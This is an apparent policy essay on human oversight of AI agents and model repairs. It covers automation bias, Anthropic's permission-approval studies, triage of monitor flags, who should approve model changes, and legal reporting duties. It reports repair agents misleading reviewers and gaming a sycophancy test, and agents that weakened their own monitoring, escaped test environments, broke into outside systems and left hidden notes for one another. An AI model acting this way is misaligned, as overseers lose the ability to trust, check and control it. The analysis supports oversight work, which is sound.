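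Reviewers might accept a colleague's finished but mistaken proposal as readily as an automated one. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* describes three studies by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc in which participants used a predicted score to judge teachers. Participants were no more likely to follow the score if it came from an algorithm than if it came from a human expert, and a sample of civil servants was less likely to follow the algorithm's score.

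### Approving an agent's actions

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. The company calls the result *approval fatigue*, meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

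The approval rate alone can't prove carelessness, because if 97% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with an obviously dangerous command that had no effect if approved. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. They caught the command 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

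Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which makes it possible to fill in the whole table.

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Human review was a weak second check here. Adding the testers to the classifier would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to only 943, partly because the testers tended to miss the same commands as the classifier. They caught about 15% of the commands it caught, but only 5% of those it missed.

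Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue made them miss more, but it wasn't the main cause, since they missed about five out of six even when fresh.

The reviewers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing at stake. An engineer might read more carefully when a command could delete her own database. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the comparison, because it was making the classifier the default. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

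Claude Code users treat plans differently from permission requests, rejecting 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Some users must have rejected a plan only because they wanted something else, so the figure doesn't measure how well people spot danger, but it does indicate that they read plans. Plans come up less often than permission requests, and they involve choices the user probably has an opinion about. A recommendation to change a model is more like a plan than like one of many permission requests.

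### Does adding a person improve the decision?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reported differences as *Hedges' g*, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone (*g* = −0.23).

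People and AI together beat either alone when the people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. In a similar task with pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

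The overall loss may not persist with newer systems. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss when restricted to studies from 2022 and 2023. However, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the data. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53, from 1,955 results) but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35, from the 171 results that allowed the comparison). The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong.

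A human approver can be worth keeping even when the company's repair system is more accurate than she is. Most of these experiments measured something like accuracy, which counts a harmless mistake the same as a disastrous one. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, of which 90 are good and prevent 10 units of harm each, while 10 are bad and cause 100 units each. Without review, they cause 100 more units of harm than they prevent. If an approver rejects five of the bad ones and 20 of the good ones, the rest prevent 200 more units than they cause, even though the share of correct decisions falls from 90% to 75%.

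### What withholding recommendations costs

The same research gives strong reasons for people to work with automated help. In both of Vaccaro's analyses, AI advice improved human performance on average. Most of the studies in Goddard's review also found that people did better with decision support. In a study by Westbrook, clinicians answered 29% of questions correctly before using an information system and 50% afterwards. They changed a right answer to a wrong one in 7% of cases, so they must have corrected a wrong answer in about 28%.

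By a rough estimate, advice reduces errors overall unless more than about 62% of it is wrong (20/32). This assumes that right advice lowers the error rate by 20 points, and it uses the increase of about 12 points that wrong advice caused in Goddard's pooled studies. The estimate ignores the severity of errors, as Vaccaro's averages do, and the harm from a single wrong repair can outweigh the benefit of many right ones.

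Unaided reviewers also make mistakes. At Anthropic, they dismissed correct warnings about training environments as false alarms. Anthropic's researchers corrected their first diagnosis of the break-ins only after replays and scoring that people could not have done by hand in six weeks. If they had refused machine help because it might mislead them, they would probably have kept the wrong diagnosis longer.

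People can also reject good advice. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a study by Agarwal and colleagues in which people discounted correct AI advice. An approver who hears only about automation bias may start to reject sound repairs, which leaves users with a model that still misbehaves.

### What carries over to model changes

Expertise will probably help approvers catch more bad recommendations, but not all of them, as it did with the radiologists. Having approvers decide as a group may not help. *Check the box!*, a paper on AI in hiring, describes a flight-simulator study in which crews were as prone to automation bias as individuals. Participants in that study did better if they had learned about the bias and been urged to verify the system.

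Approvers may also become less careful as the system improves. Goddard reports that people monitor an automated system less well when it is highly but not perfectly reliable. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with better AI read applications less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with deliberately imperfect AI. Suppose a repair system is wrong 10% of the time and the approver catches 60% of its mistakes. Then 4% of its recommendations are mistakes that get through. If the system improves and is wrong only 5% of the time, but the approver catches only 10% of its mistakes, 4.5% get through.

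An approver has some advantages that the people in these experiments lacked. The radiologists had an image and a suggestion, and couldn't get more evidence. The approver of a new system prompt can ask for another test, try the assistant herself or wait until tomorrow, and she might see only a few proposals a week.

In other respects, a person reviewing a model repair is worse placed than a doctor. A radiologist can look at the tumour, but nobody can tell from a model's weights whether it still defers to mistaken customers. The reviewer depends on tests and transcripts, which may have been selected by the system that wrote the recommendation. She may never learn that a repair she approved had failed, so she learns little from experience. This fits the concern of Bowkis and colleagues that reviewers will miss errors in machine-written alignment research. The share of bad advice also differs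 from that in the medical studies, where it was 30% for mammography and 50% in the trial with physicians. People may be less alert to mistakes that turn up once a month.

Noticing a fault only helps if the approver acts on it. Some of OpenAI's testers had doubts about the GPT-4o update, but OpenAI released it anyway because test results were good.

### A thousand flags a day

Someone has to decide which flags need a correction. The monitor in the earlier example raised about 1,090 flags a day, of which 90 were real failures. If each flag takes ten minutes to review, a day's flags take about 182 hours. To review them seven days a week, the developer would need about 32 people working 40-hour weeks without breaks.

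Several methods could reduce the work. The row for ranking uses invented figures, in which 20 of the 90 failures are serious and the top fifth of the list contains 18 of those and 25 of the others. The row for the AI model uses Anthropic's measurements of its two-stage Claude Code classifier. The second stage cut false alarms from 8.5% of harmless actions to 0.4%, but raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. It therefore kept about 5% of the first stage's false alarms and 89% of its correct alarms.

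| What people read | Flags | Hours a day | Real failures among them | What they miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,090 | 182 | 90 | Whatever tired reviewers overlook |
| A random tenth | 109 | 18 | 9 | Most failures, and nearly all the rare kinds |
| The top fifth by severity | 218 | 36 | 43 | Failures that look minor |
| What an AI model passes on | 127 | 21 | 80 | Failures that the model finds excusable |

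A random sample of the flags misses most individual failures but is likely to include common faults. If one fault causes 30 of the flags, a random 10% sample has a 96% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.9³⁰). A fault that causes only one flag has a 90% chance of being missed. The sample also gives an unbiased estimate of how many flags are real, which the other methods can't.

Ranking directs people to the worst cases if the ranking is right, but it can be wrong. For example, when two OpenAI agents weakened their own monitoring, neither case received the rating that would have alerted the security team immediately.

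The first pass by an AI model looks best in the table, but Anthropic tested the classifier on only 52 real dangerous actions, so the 17% miss rate could easily be 10% or 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Failures missed this way would never reach a human reviewer. The developer could have someone read a random 5% of the discarded flags, which would take about eight hours a day and find a wrongly discarded failure about every two days.

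The table assumes that people correctly judge every flag they read. If they instead recognise only half of the real failures when 92% of the flags are false, but 90% when most of the flags are real, they would find 45 failures by reading every flag and 72 by reading only those the model passes on. These recognition rates are guesses, but they illustrate how people could find more failures by reading fewer flags.

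The 90 failures might also have only five causes. A system that groups them by cause can send an approver five recommendations instead of 90 cases, so she can spend an hour on each. But one wrong grouping then affects many cases.

### Ways of presenting a recommendation

A single proposal, such as "delete this line from the prompt", is the quickest kind of advice to deal with, but also the kind people seem most likely to follow when it is wrong. Goddard describes an experiment by Sarter in which displays that reported a system's status misled people less than displays that told them what to do. She explains that a command removes a step from the user's decision, which is tempting under time pressure. In a study by Berner, doctors were more likely to change their answers to match wrong advice when the screen displayed it prominently.

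Offering the approver several options makes her compare them. For the broadband assistant, the system might offer to delete the line, rewrite it or retrain the model. This helps if one of the options is right. If all three rest on the same mistaken diagnosis, she will only think she has considered the alternatives. The options would be more useful if they assumed different causes of the failure, and a random order would keep her from simply taking the first. Goddard and colleagues don't include offering several options among the remedies they highlight.

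One option is to give people information instead of a recommendation. The system could show the approver the chats, the customer's record and the replays without the suspect line, and reveal its proposal only after she has read them. The eye-tracking results suggest why this order could help, because she would examine the evidence before seeing a proposal that might make that seem unnecessary. It takes longer, and she may form a wrong view and then defend it against a correct proposal.

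Many developers would also want to show explanations and confidence levels, but the evidence on whether they help is mixed. Dratsch, in an interview with the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), proposed showing the probability of each output. Goddard cites an experiment by McGuirl in which people judged better when to rely on advice if each piece had its own confidence level than if they saw one fixed figure for the whole system. However, a 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence levels significantly affected performance. In 2026 they found larger gains over unaided people in experiments that included AI explanations, though they warn that other features of those experiments could be responsible. Explanations can make good and bad advice equally persuasive, and then their overall effect depends on how much of the advice is good.

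The company could also require the approver to record her own diagnosis before she sees the system's. In several of the studies in Goddard's review, doctors answered before and after using the software. They still switched from right to wrong in 6% to 11% of cases, so committing to an answer first doesn't remove the bias. But it lets the company see every change of mind and later check which ones were mistakes. If her diagnosis matches the system's, the agreement is also evidence that the diagnosis is right, because she reached it separately. At an hour each, five recommendations a day would take five hours, and reviewing all 1,090 flags this way would occupy about 136 people.

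Finally, a company can plant bad proposals to measure whether approvers are paying attention, as Anthropic did with its testers. The software must discard any planted proposal that someone approves. Measuring one person's vigilance is slow, because an approver who sees five proposals a day, one in ten of them planted, needs about 40 working days to see 20 planted ones. If she catches half of those, the 95% interval for her catch rate is still about 28% to 72%. Planting might also keep her alert, since Goddard reports that people monitored automation better when its reliability varied. But she loses time on fake proposals, and she may learn to recognise them without getting better at spotting real mistakes.

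Another drawback of demanding more care is that people avoid checks that annoy them. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had switched off permission requests at some point or chosen not to be asked again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests off. Users at business customers that adopted the classifier submitted about 25% more code changes, though they may have been more productive anyway. A company would do better to reserve slow procedures for corrections that are hard to reverse, such as changes to weights, and to require only a single proposal for a prompt edit that someone can undo in minutes.

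### Written summaries from repair agents

The short papers that Anthropic's repair agents wrote before training could help an approver review their methods. Chen and colleagues required each paper to include a motivation, at least five references, the training objective, the settings, a description of how the agent built its data and a declaration that the agent had followed the rules. AI monitors checked the code for rule-breaking and compared it with the paper. They rejected the method if the two differed materially or if the paper left out something a reader would need to repeat the work. Any later edit to the code required a new approval.

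A reviewer can learn a good deal from such a summary. She can use the summary of the deception repair, for example, to check whether the training data includes examples that stop the model from ignoring true information, and to judge whether the method addresses the suspected cause and whether it resembles one that has failed before.

The reviewer can't tell from the summary whether the repair worked, because the agent writes it before there are any results. It also doesn't show that the tests measure the right failure or that the thousands of training examples are sound. The program that generates the examples can match its description exactly and still produce bad data.

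The agent also writes the summary to get its method approved. In eight of the 39 methods flagged for cheating, the agent tried to mislead the proposal's reviewer. One agent planned to copy the format of a sycophancy test into its training data and noted that it could "defend it as a generic pressure pattern". None of these eight methods reached the top three on a leaderboard, but they show that a well-argued summary is weak evidence of an honest method.

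Anthropic dealt with a similar problem in Claude Code by hiding the agent's messages from the classifier that approves its actions, so that the agent couldn't talk it into approving a dangerous one. The classifier did worse on real cases when it was also given the agent's messages and the output of its tools. A human approver needs to read the agent's argument for a repair at some point, but she could first look at the changed code, a sample of the training data and the test results.

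An approver needs to read only the summaries of the few repairs a developer might use, rather than all 1,601, which would take about 267 hours at ten minutes each. But those few could be among the hardest to follow. Chen's team found that the agents' methods became more complicated as a run went on, and that later methods also scored higher. Among methods from the same stage of a run, however, the link between complexity and score weakened or reversed, so a developer could choose the simpler of two similar repairs without expecting a much lower score.

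The summaries were meant to let people understand and verify the methods, but the paper's main text reports no test of whether readers catch faults in them. A developer could test this by adding a fault, such as training data that would teach a model to refuse harmless requests, to half of a set of summaries and counting how many of the faults its reviewers find.

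## Who should approve a change to a deployed model?

Whoever approves a correction must understand the failure, decide before the harm grows, and have the power to put the change into effect. It also helps if they have something to lose from a bad decision. No candidate meets all of these conditions. A customer talking to a broadband company's assistant can stop it immediately but knows nothing about its weights. The developer's board can order any change but may not meet for a month.

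| Candidate | What they know | How fast they can act | What they stand to lose | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | What she asked for | Seconds, if she is watching | Her own time and money | Stop her session, complain |
| Business that deploys the model | Its customers, records and prompt | Minutes to days | Customers, refunds, legal claims | Change the prompt and tools, drop the model |
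| Developer's on-call staff | The alert and the transcript | Minutes | Little, beyond blame for a bad call | Pause work, restrict access |
| Developer's safety group | Test results and past failures | Days | Its standing in the company | Usually only advise |
| Executives and board | The whole business, mostly second-hand | Hours for executives, weeks for a board | Revenue, reputation, legal penalties | Order any correction |
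| Outside evaluators | What the developer lets them see | Weeks to months | Reputation and future access | Publish their findings |
| Regulators | Reports from many companies | Usually months, occasionally a day | Public trust | Fine a company, restrict or ban a model |
| AI system | More logs than any person could read | Seconds | Nothing | Whatever people permit |

### Users and the businesses that serve them

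A user is the obvious person to stop her own session, because she knows what she wanted and a needless stop wastes only her time. She is much less suited to judging whether the model should change. The broadband customer liked the wrong answer she got, and early users liked the sycophantic GPT-4o. A user may also want an agent to continue a task that harms someone else.

The broadband company knows things the model's developer doesn't, such as when each contract ends and which mistakes cost customers money. It can edit the prompt the same afternoon, and it has to deal with the complaints if the edit fails. But it sees only its own chats, so it can't tell whether the fault also affects the developer's other customers. It may also have less incentive to correct the fault, because it collects a fee each time the assistant wrongly tells a customer that her contract has ended.

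### The developer's own people

On-call staff can respond within minutes. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that a model in training reached the live internet in September 2026 through a badly configured network service. OpenAI's monitor flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. OpenAI also replayed the Hugging Face attack with its new monitoring. The alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment, which would have given an engineer more than 30 hours to stop them before they broke into Hugging Face. However, OpenAI knew what the replay contained when it chose the test.

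OpenAI can now stop a research job almost immediately after someone decides to. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, which OpenAI announced in November. Each job must provide an identification number whenever it needs output from a model. If a monitor cancels the number, the model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, every job stops. Control Room doesn't depend on the job's own code, which researchers change often and an agent might be able to edit.

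An on-call engineer can reasonably decide to contain a model, but not to repair its weights. With one alert and half an hour, she has no way to judge how further training would affect millions of conversations. She can also respond only to what the monitors cover. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that OpenAI used to watch only its "highest risk workloads" closely, and that its agents left one another notes on a message board for months without employees knowing.

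A safety group is better placed to judge a repair. Its members know how the tests work, remember which earlier repairs failed, and don't have a product to launch. But in most companies they only advise, so a release can go ahead over their objections, much as the GPT-4o update did despite testers' doubts. A veto would prevent that, but it could make the group too cautious, since people would blame it for accidents and rarely credit it for useful products. One compromise is to let executives overrule the group only in writing, with reasons the board will see.

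Executives can approve disruption that nobody below them could. After the September breach, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. An on-call engineer could start such a pause but could hardly keep it going. But executives also gain the most from carrying on. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" and a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested these allegations yet. A board can restrain executives, but it gets most of its information about the company from them.

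### Outsiders

Outside evaluators don't profit directly from a release, and they may notice assumptions that everyone inside the company shares. But they depend on the company for access and often for future work. They also arrive late, and a team that needs weeks to reach a conclusion can't approve each repair, though it can review how the developer approves them.

Regulators are the only candidates who can act for people with no connection to the developer or its customers, such as the owner of a website that an agent attacks. They can also bind every competitor at once, so that a careful company doesn't lose business to a careless one. But they know little about any particular model, and their orders can be crude. In June 2026, export controls aimed at foreign nationals cut off everyone's access to Fable 5.

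OpenAI has proposed something between self-regulation and case-by-case government approval. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass an agreed level of capability. For the first level, they would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. They leave open who would enforce this and what governments would do, and until someone settles who examines the proof, each company would in effect approve its own models. They prefer to set the levels using a measure based on how well a model predicts text, but outsiders can't check the values OpenAI has published.

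### The AI system itself

A repair system may have read every relevant log and run every test, and it doesn't get tired. Anthropic's classifier caught far more dangerous commands than the human testers did. If a repair system makes better decisions than people, requiring a person's approval will sometimes keep a faulty model in use for longer.

Nobody can fine a repair system, dismiss it or make it pay a customer back, however accurate it is. It may also be closely related to the model it is correcting and share that model's faults. If it could approve changes to its own successor, a fault in its judgement could pass from one version to the next, with no point at which people could stop it.

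OpenAI asks its models to apply human values in unfamiliar situations while remaining subject to human oversight, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, which covers the version of the Model Spec published on 29 October. OpenAI concedes that its current models don't fully reflect the new text. Altman and Brockman argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand. Their argument gives an approver a reason to reject a repair nobody can explain, even if it has the best score.

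### Many people who can stop, few who can restart

O'Brien and colleagues sensibly aim to divide authority so that corrections happen when they are needed and not otherwise. They decline to say who should have that authority, but they describe two arrangements from other industries.

On Toyota's production line, any worker can pull the *Andon cord* to stop work when something looks wrong. Amazon's customer-service staff can similarly take a defective product off sale. In the COVID-19 vaccine trials, a doctor who saw a participant fall ill had to tell the company, which told the regulator and an independent safety board. Either the company or the board could pause the trial. The board then investigated and recommended whether to restart, and regulators reviewed its recommendation. This could be slow, because AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in several countries.

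In both arrangements, stopping takes fewer people than restarting. An example with invented figures shows why this works. Suppose three people each recognise 60% of real failures and mistake 2% of harmless sessions for failures. If their mistakes are independent, the rates of caught failures and false alarms depend heavily on how many people must agree.

| Rule for stopping | Real failures stopped | Harmless sessions stopped |
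|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three can stop it | 94% | 5.9% |
| Two must agree | 65% | 0.1% |
| All three must agree | 22% | Under 0.001% |

The first rule suits containment, where a needless stop does little harm. It also suits the release of a repair, if any one of the three can block it. They would then block 94% of the bad repairs and delay about 6% of the good ones. The benefit is smaller if the three tend to overlook the same things, as the testers and the classifier did in Anthropic's experiment. It could disappear if each checks less carefully because the other two are also checking.

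### What developers' rules say

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that the large developers' published safety policies include conditions for halting development and some form of internal and external oversight. In the three policies considered here, the company itself makes the final decision.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company reviews whether safeguards are good enough. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can recommend approving a release, testing further or strengthening the safeguards. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

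Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting this framework. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the new version yet, and its *Safety* news page listed none between 7 October and 9 November. But the company has already changed its practice. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The goal is a *safety case*, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. By November, OpenAI required every research job in which a model acts as an agent to be linked to an approved safety case. In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, a model needs a safety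 review to advance from each stage to the next. The Safety Advisory Group may review the results, but doesn't do so automatically.

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a named Responsible Scaling Officer coordinates safety decisions across the company. Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped an earlier pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. It relies instead on regular Risk Reports, a published roadmap and more outside review. Supporters point out that a rigid promise can force a company to spend its effort on the wrong protection. The objection is that a flexible policy leaves the hardest decisions to people who profit from going ahead, when they are under the most pressure.

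Version 3 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) sets *critical capability levels*, at which a model could do severe harm without further protection. When a model reaches one, the company prepares a safety case before releasing the model, and an internal governance body decides whether the case is adequate.

These policies deal mainly with severe harm, such as help with biological weapons. A repair for sycophancy would normally fall below their thresholds. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, suggests how such a repair would be handled. OpenAI reassesses a model's risks if further post-training materially changes its capabilities, or after a serious incident. When it releases an updated model, it may run only lighter tests. Lighter tests are reasonable for small updates, but the GPT-4o update also looked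 small. A developer therefore needs a separate rule for ordinary repairs, with its own named approver.

### When someone goes round the approver

On 14 May 2025, someone at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, changed the system prompt of its chatbot Grok on the social network X. The new text directed Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic. Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated subjects, such as baseball. xAI said the change was unauthorised and had bypassed its review process for prompts.

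xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have a team on duty at all hours for problems that its automated systems missed. Preventing unreviewed changes matters most. xAI already had a rule that someone else must review a change, but its software evidently let one go live without that review. OpenAI's framework lists approval by several people among the controls that protect unreleased weights. A system prompt that reaches millions of users should have the same protection, and so should any repair agent's permission to publish one.

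Publishing the prompts lets outsiders see a bad change, but only after it has taken effect. It also doesn't prevent an authorised change from causing harm. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI blamed an update to the software that feeds instructions to the bot, and said the update had been active for 16 hours. An approver who checks only that a change followed the procedure would miss a fault like that, unless the procedure includes testing.

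### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had reached agreements with four organisations.

| Organisation | What it examines at OpenAI |
|---|---|
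| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| Goodfire | The internal activity of models during training |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests after training |

ITPro reports that the evaluators can see some of what OpenAI's researchers see, including checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the assessment. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but Goodfire will also publish its findings.

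Apollo's terms are the best documented. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes them at length. Six people will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. They will test the claims that training didn't reward subversion, that demanding tests don't provoke it, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

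The last term gives Apollo some leverage, because a refusal would look bad. Even so, thezvi, who welcomes the choice of evaluators, argues that these arrangements fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. The criticism seems fair, because an employee can rely on what a colleague tells her without the company's confirmation, and OpenAI provides access according to the needs of each assessment. OpenAI presents the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that it and other companies signed in September. The Accord sets a weaker standard than Altman's promise.

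METR's agreement with Anthropic about the four break-ins looks more open. Anthropic allows METR to read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with it. The eight-week period can be extended only if both sides agree, so METR depends partly on Anthropic's stated intention to give it as much time as it needs.

Under their published terms, none of these evaluators approves corrections. They can tell the public that a developer's process is poor, which may lead the developer to improve it. A company that wanted more from them could ask them to hold the reserved test for important repairs and report only the results and the number of attempts. That would take them days instead of months, and the company would still decide whether to approve each repair.

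### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not learn of this until August, and it told the Australian government on 10 September, 10 to 40 days later.

The Australian government had the most urgent decisions to make, though it wouldn't ordinarily be listed as an approver because it was neither the agent's user nor the business deploying it. Only the government, as the portal's owner, could close the security gap, check what else had come through it, and decide whether to warn anyone whose information was in the files. It couldn't start until OpenAI notified it.

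A developer has some reason to wait before reporting an incident, because it needs to establish what happened and a false report wastes the affected party's time. Anthropic explained that its wish to disclose the July break-ins quickly had limited its first analysis, which turned out to be wrong. But a developer can still tell the affected party within a day or two which files the agent opened and when, and give its view of the cause later. The owner of the portal can change a password without knowing whether the model was reckless or confused.

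### What the law requires

The main legal duties fall on the *provider* that develops a system or model and the *deployer* that uses it. The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules. Its duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

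| Law | Who must act | What they must do | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 (high-risk) | Provider | Build the system so that people can oversee, override and stop it | Before sale |
| Article 20 (high-risk) | Provider | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the rules, and tell deployers | Immediately |
| Article 26 (high-risk) | Deployer | Assign trained people with the authority to oversee the system; suspend it if it poses a risk, and tell the provider and the authorities | Without undue delay; immediately after a serious incident |
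| Article 73 (high-risk) | Provider | Report serious incidents to the national authority | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| Article 55 (the most capable general-purpose models) | Provider | Report serious incidents and possible corrections to the EU's AI Office | Without undue delay |
| Article 93 (general-purpose models) | Provider, at the Commission's request | Reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | As the Commission requests |
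| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developer of a frontier model | Report critical safety incidents to the state | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Large frontier developer | Report safety incidents to the state | 72 hours |

For general-purpose models, a voluntary EU code of practice sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, for incident reports that are due "without undue delay". Illinois' SB 315 combines incident reporting with audits of developers. California requires large developers to explain in a published framework how they use outside assessors, but it doesn't require an outside audit, so developers can choose the assessors and what to ask them.

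These duties might not have made OpenAI report the Medicare incident any sooner. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly, covering deaths and injuries from a loss of control, catastrophic risks that actually occur, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. An agent that opens private files probably doesn't qualify unless something much worse follows. The reports also go to the authorities in California or the EU, not to the portal's owner.

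#### Does it matter that software recommended the change?

Each of these laws places its duties on a company, which must comply whether its decision came from an engineer or an AI agent's recommendation. OpenAI's framework identifies the companies as OpenAI OpCo LLC in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited in the EU.

The same is true of claims for damages. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia heard a case much like the broadband customer's. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a discount after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this and ordered it to pay him about 650 Canadian dollars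 in damages. The ruling doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but few are likely to accept the airline's argument.

A recommendation can affect when a company is considered to have known about a problem. Article 20 applies once a provider has reason to think its system breaks the rules, and the 15-day deadline in Article 73 runs from when the provider becomes aware of the incident. Suppose a monitor identifies a serious incident on 1 March, but nobody reads the alert until 20 March. The company could say it became aware on 20 March. An authority could reply that the alert made the company aware on 1 March, so the deadline has already passed. The text doesn't settle which date counts. A careful company would count from the alert, at least for alerts its system rates as serious, and would make sure someone reads those the same day.

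A recommendation that the company rejected would also be awkward evidence in court. That could tempt a company to stop generating recommendations or to delete them. Courts and regulators could reduce the temptation by giving credit to a company that recorded a sensible reason for the rejection.

Under Article 73, a provider must also inform the authorities before it investigates an incident by altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A diagnostic system that tries out one prompt after another on a live assistant could break this rule. It should save the original weights, prompt and logs, and then experiment on a copy.

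Article 14 of the EU AI Act also requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system can stay aware of automation bias and can disregard or reverse its output. Article 26 requires them to have competence, training and authority. A manager who approves 200 proposals an hour, or who needs permission to refuse one, wouldn't meet these requirements.

### Who decides about the broadband assistant

The broadband assistant probably isn't a high-risk system, so the company can largely choose its own procedure. A good starting point is that people should answer for what they control, which for the company means the prompt and the tools. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes this for cybersecurity, where it wants the law to require developers, hosting services, deployers and users each to secure their own systems. With invented details, the allocation could look like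 this:

| Decision | Who may make it | Who must be told |
|---|---|---|
| Pause a chat | The customer, the monitor or any customer-service employee | The customer, at once, with a phone number |
| Withdraw the cancellation tool | The monitor, under conditions agreed in advance, or the duty manager | The head of customer service, within an hour |
| Give the tool back | The head of customer service and the compliance officer together | The duty manager |
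| Change the instructions | The head of customer service, after a colleague has checked the test results | The developer, if the weights seem to be at fault |
| Release a retrained version | A named manager at the developer who didn't work on the repair; the safety group can block it | Every business that uses the model, 30 days ahead |
| Start using the retrained version | The head of customer service, after the company's own tests | The company's staff, and the developer if a test fails |

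The monitor and the duty manager can withdraw the tool without anyone's approval, because if they withdraw it by mistake, customers only have to phone. Withdrawing it also gives the head of customer service time to think about the prompt. Suppose ten customers a day cancel because of a wrong date and each pays a fee of £80. If the tool stays on while she takes five days to decide, customers lose £4,000. If the tool is off, 60 customers a day have to phone instead, and an employee with the record on her screen can give each of them the right date. At about £4 a call, this costs the company £1,200 over the five days.

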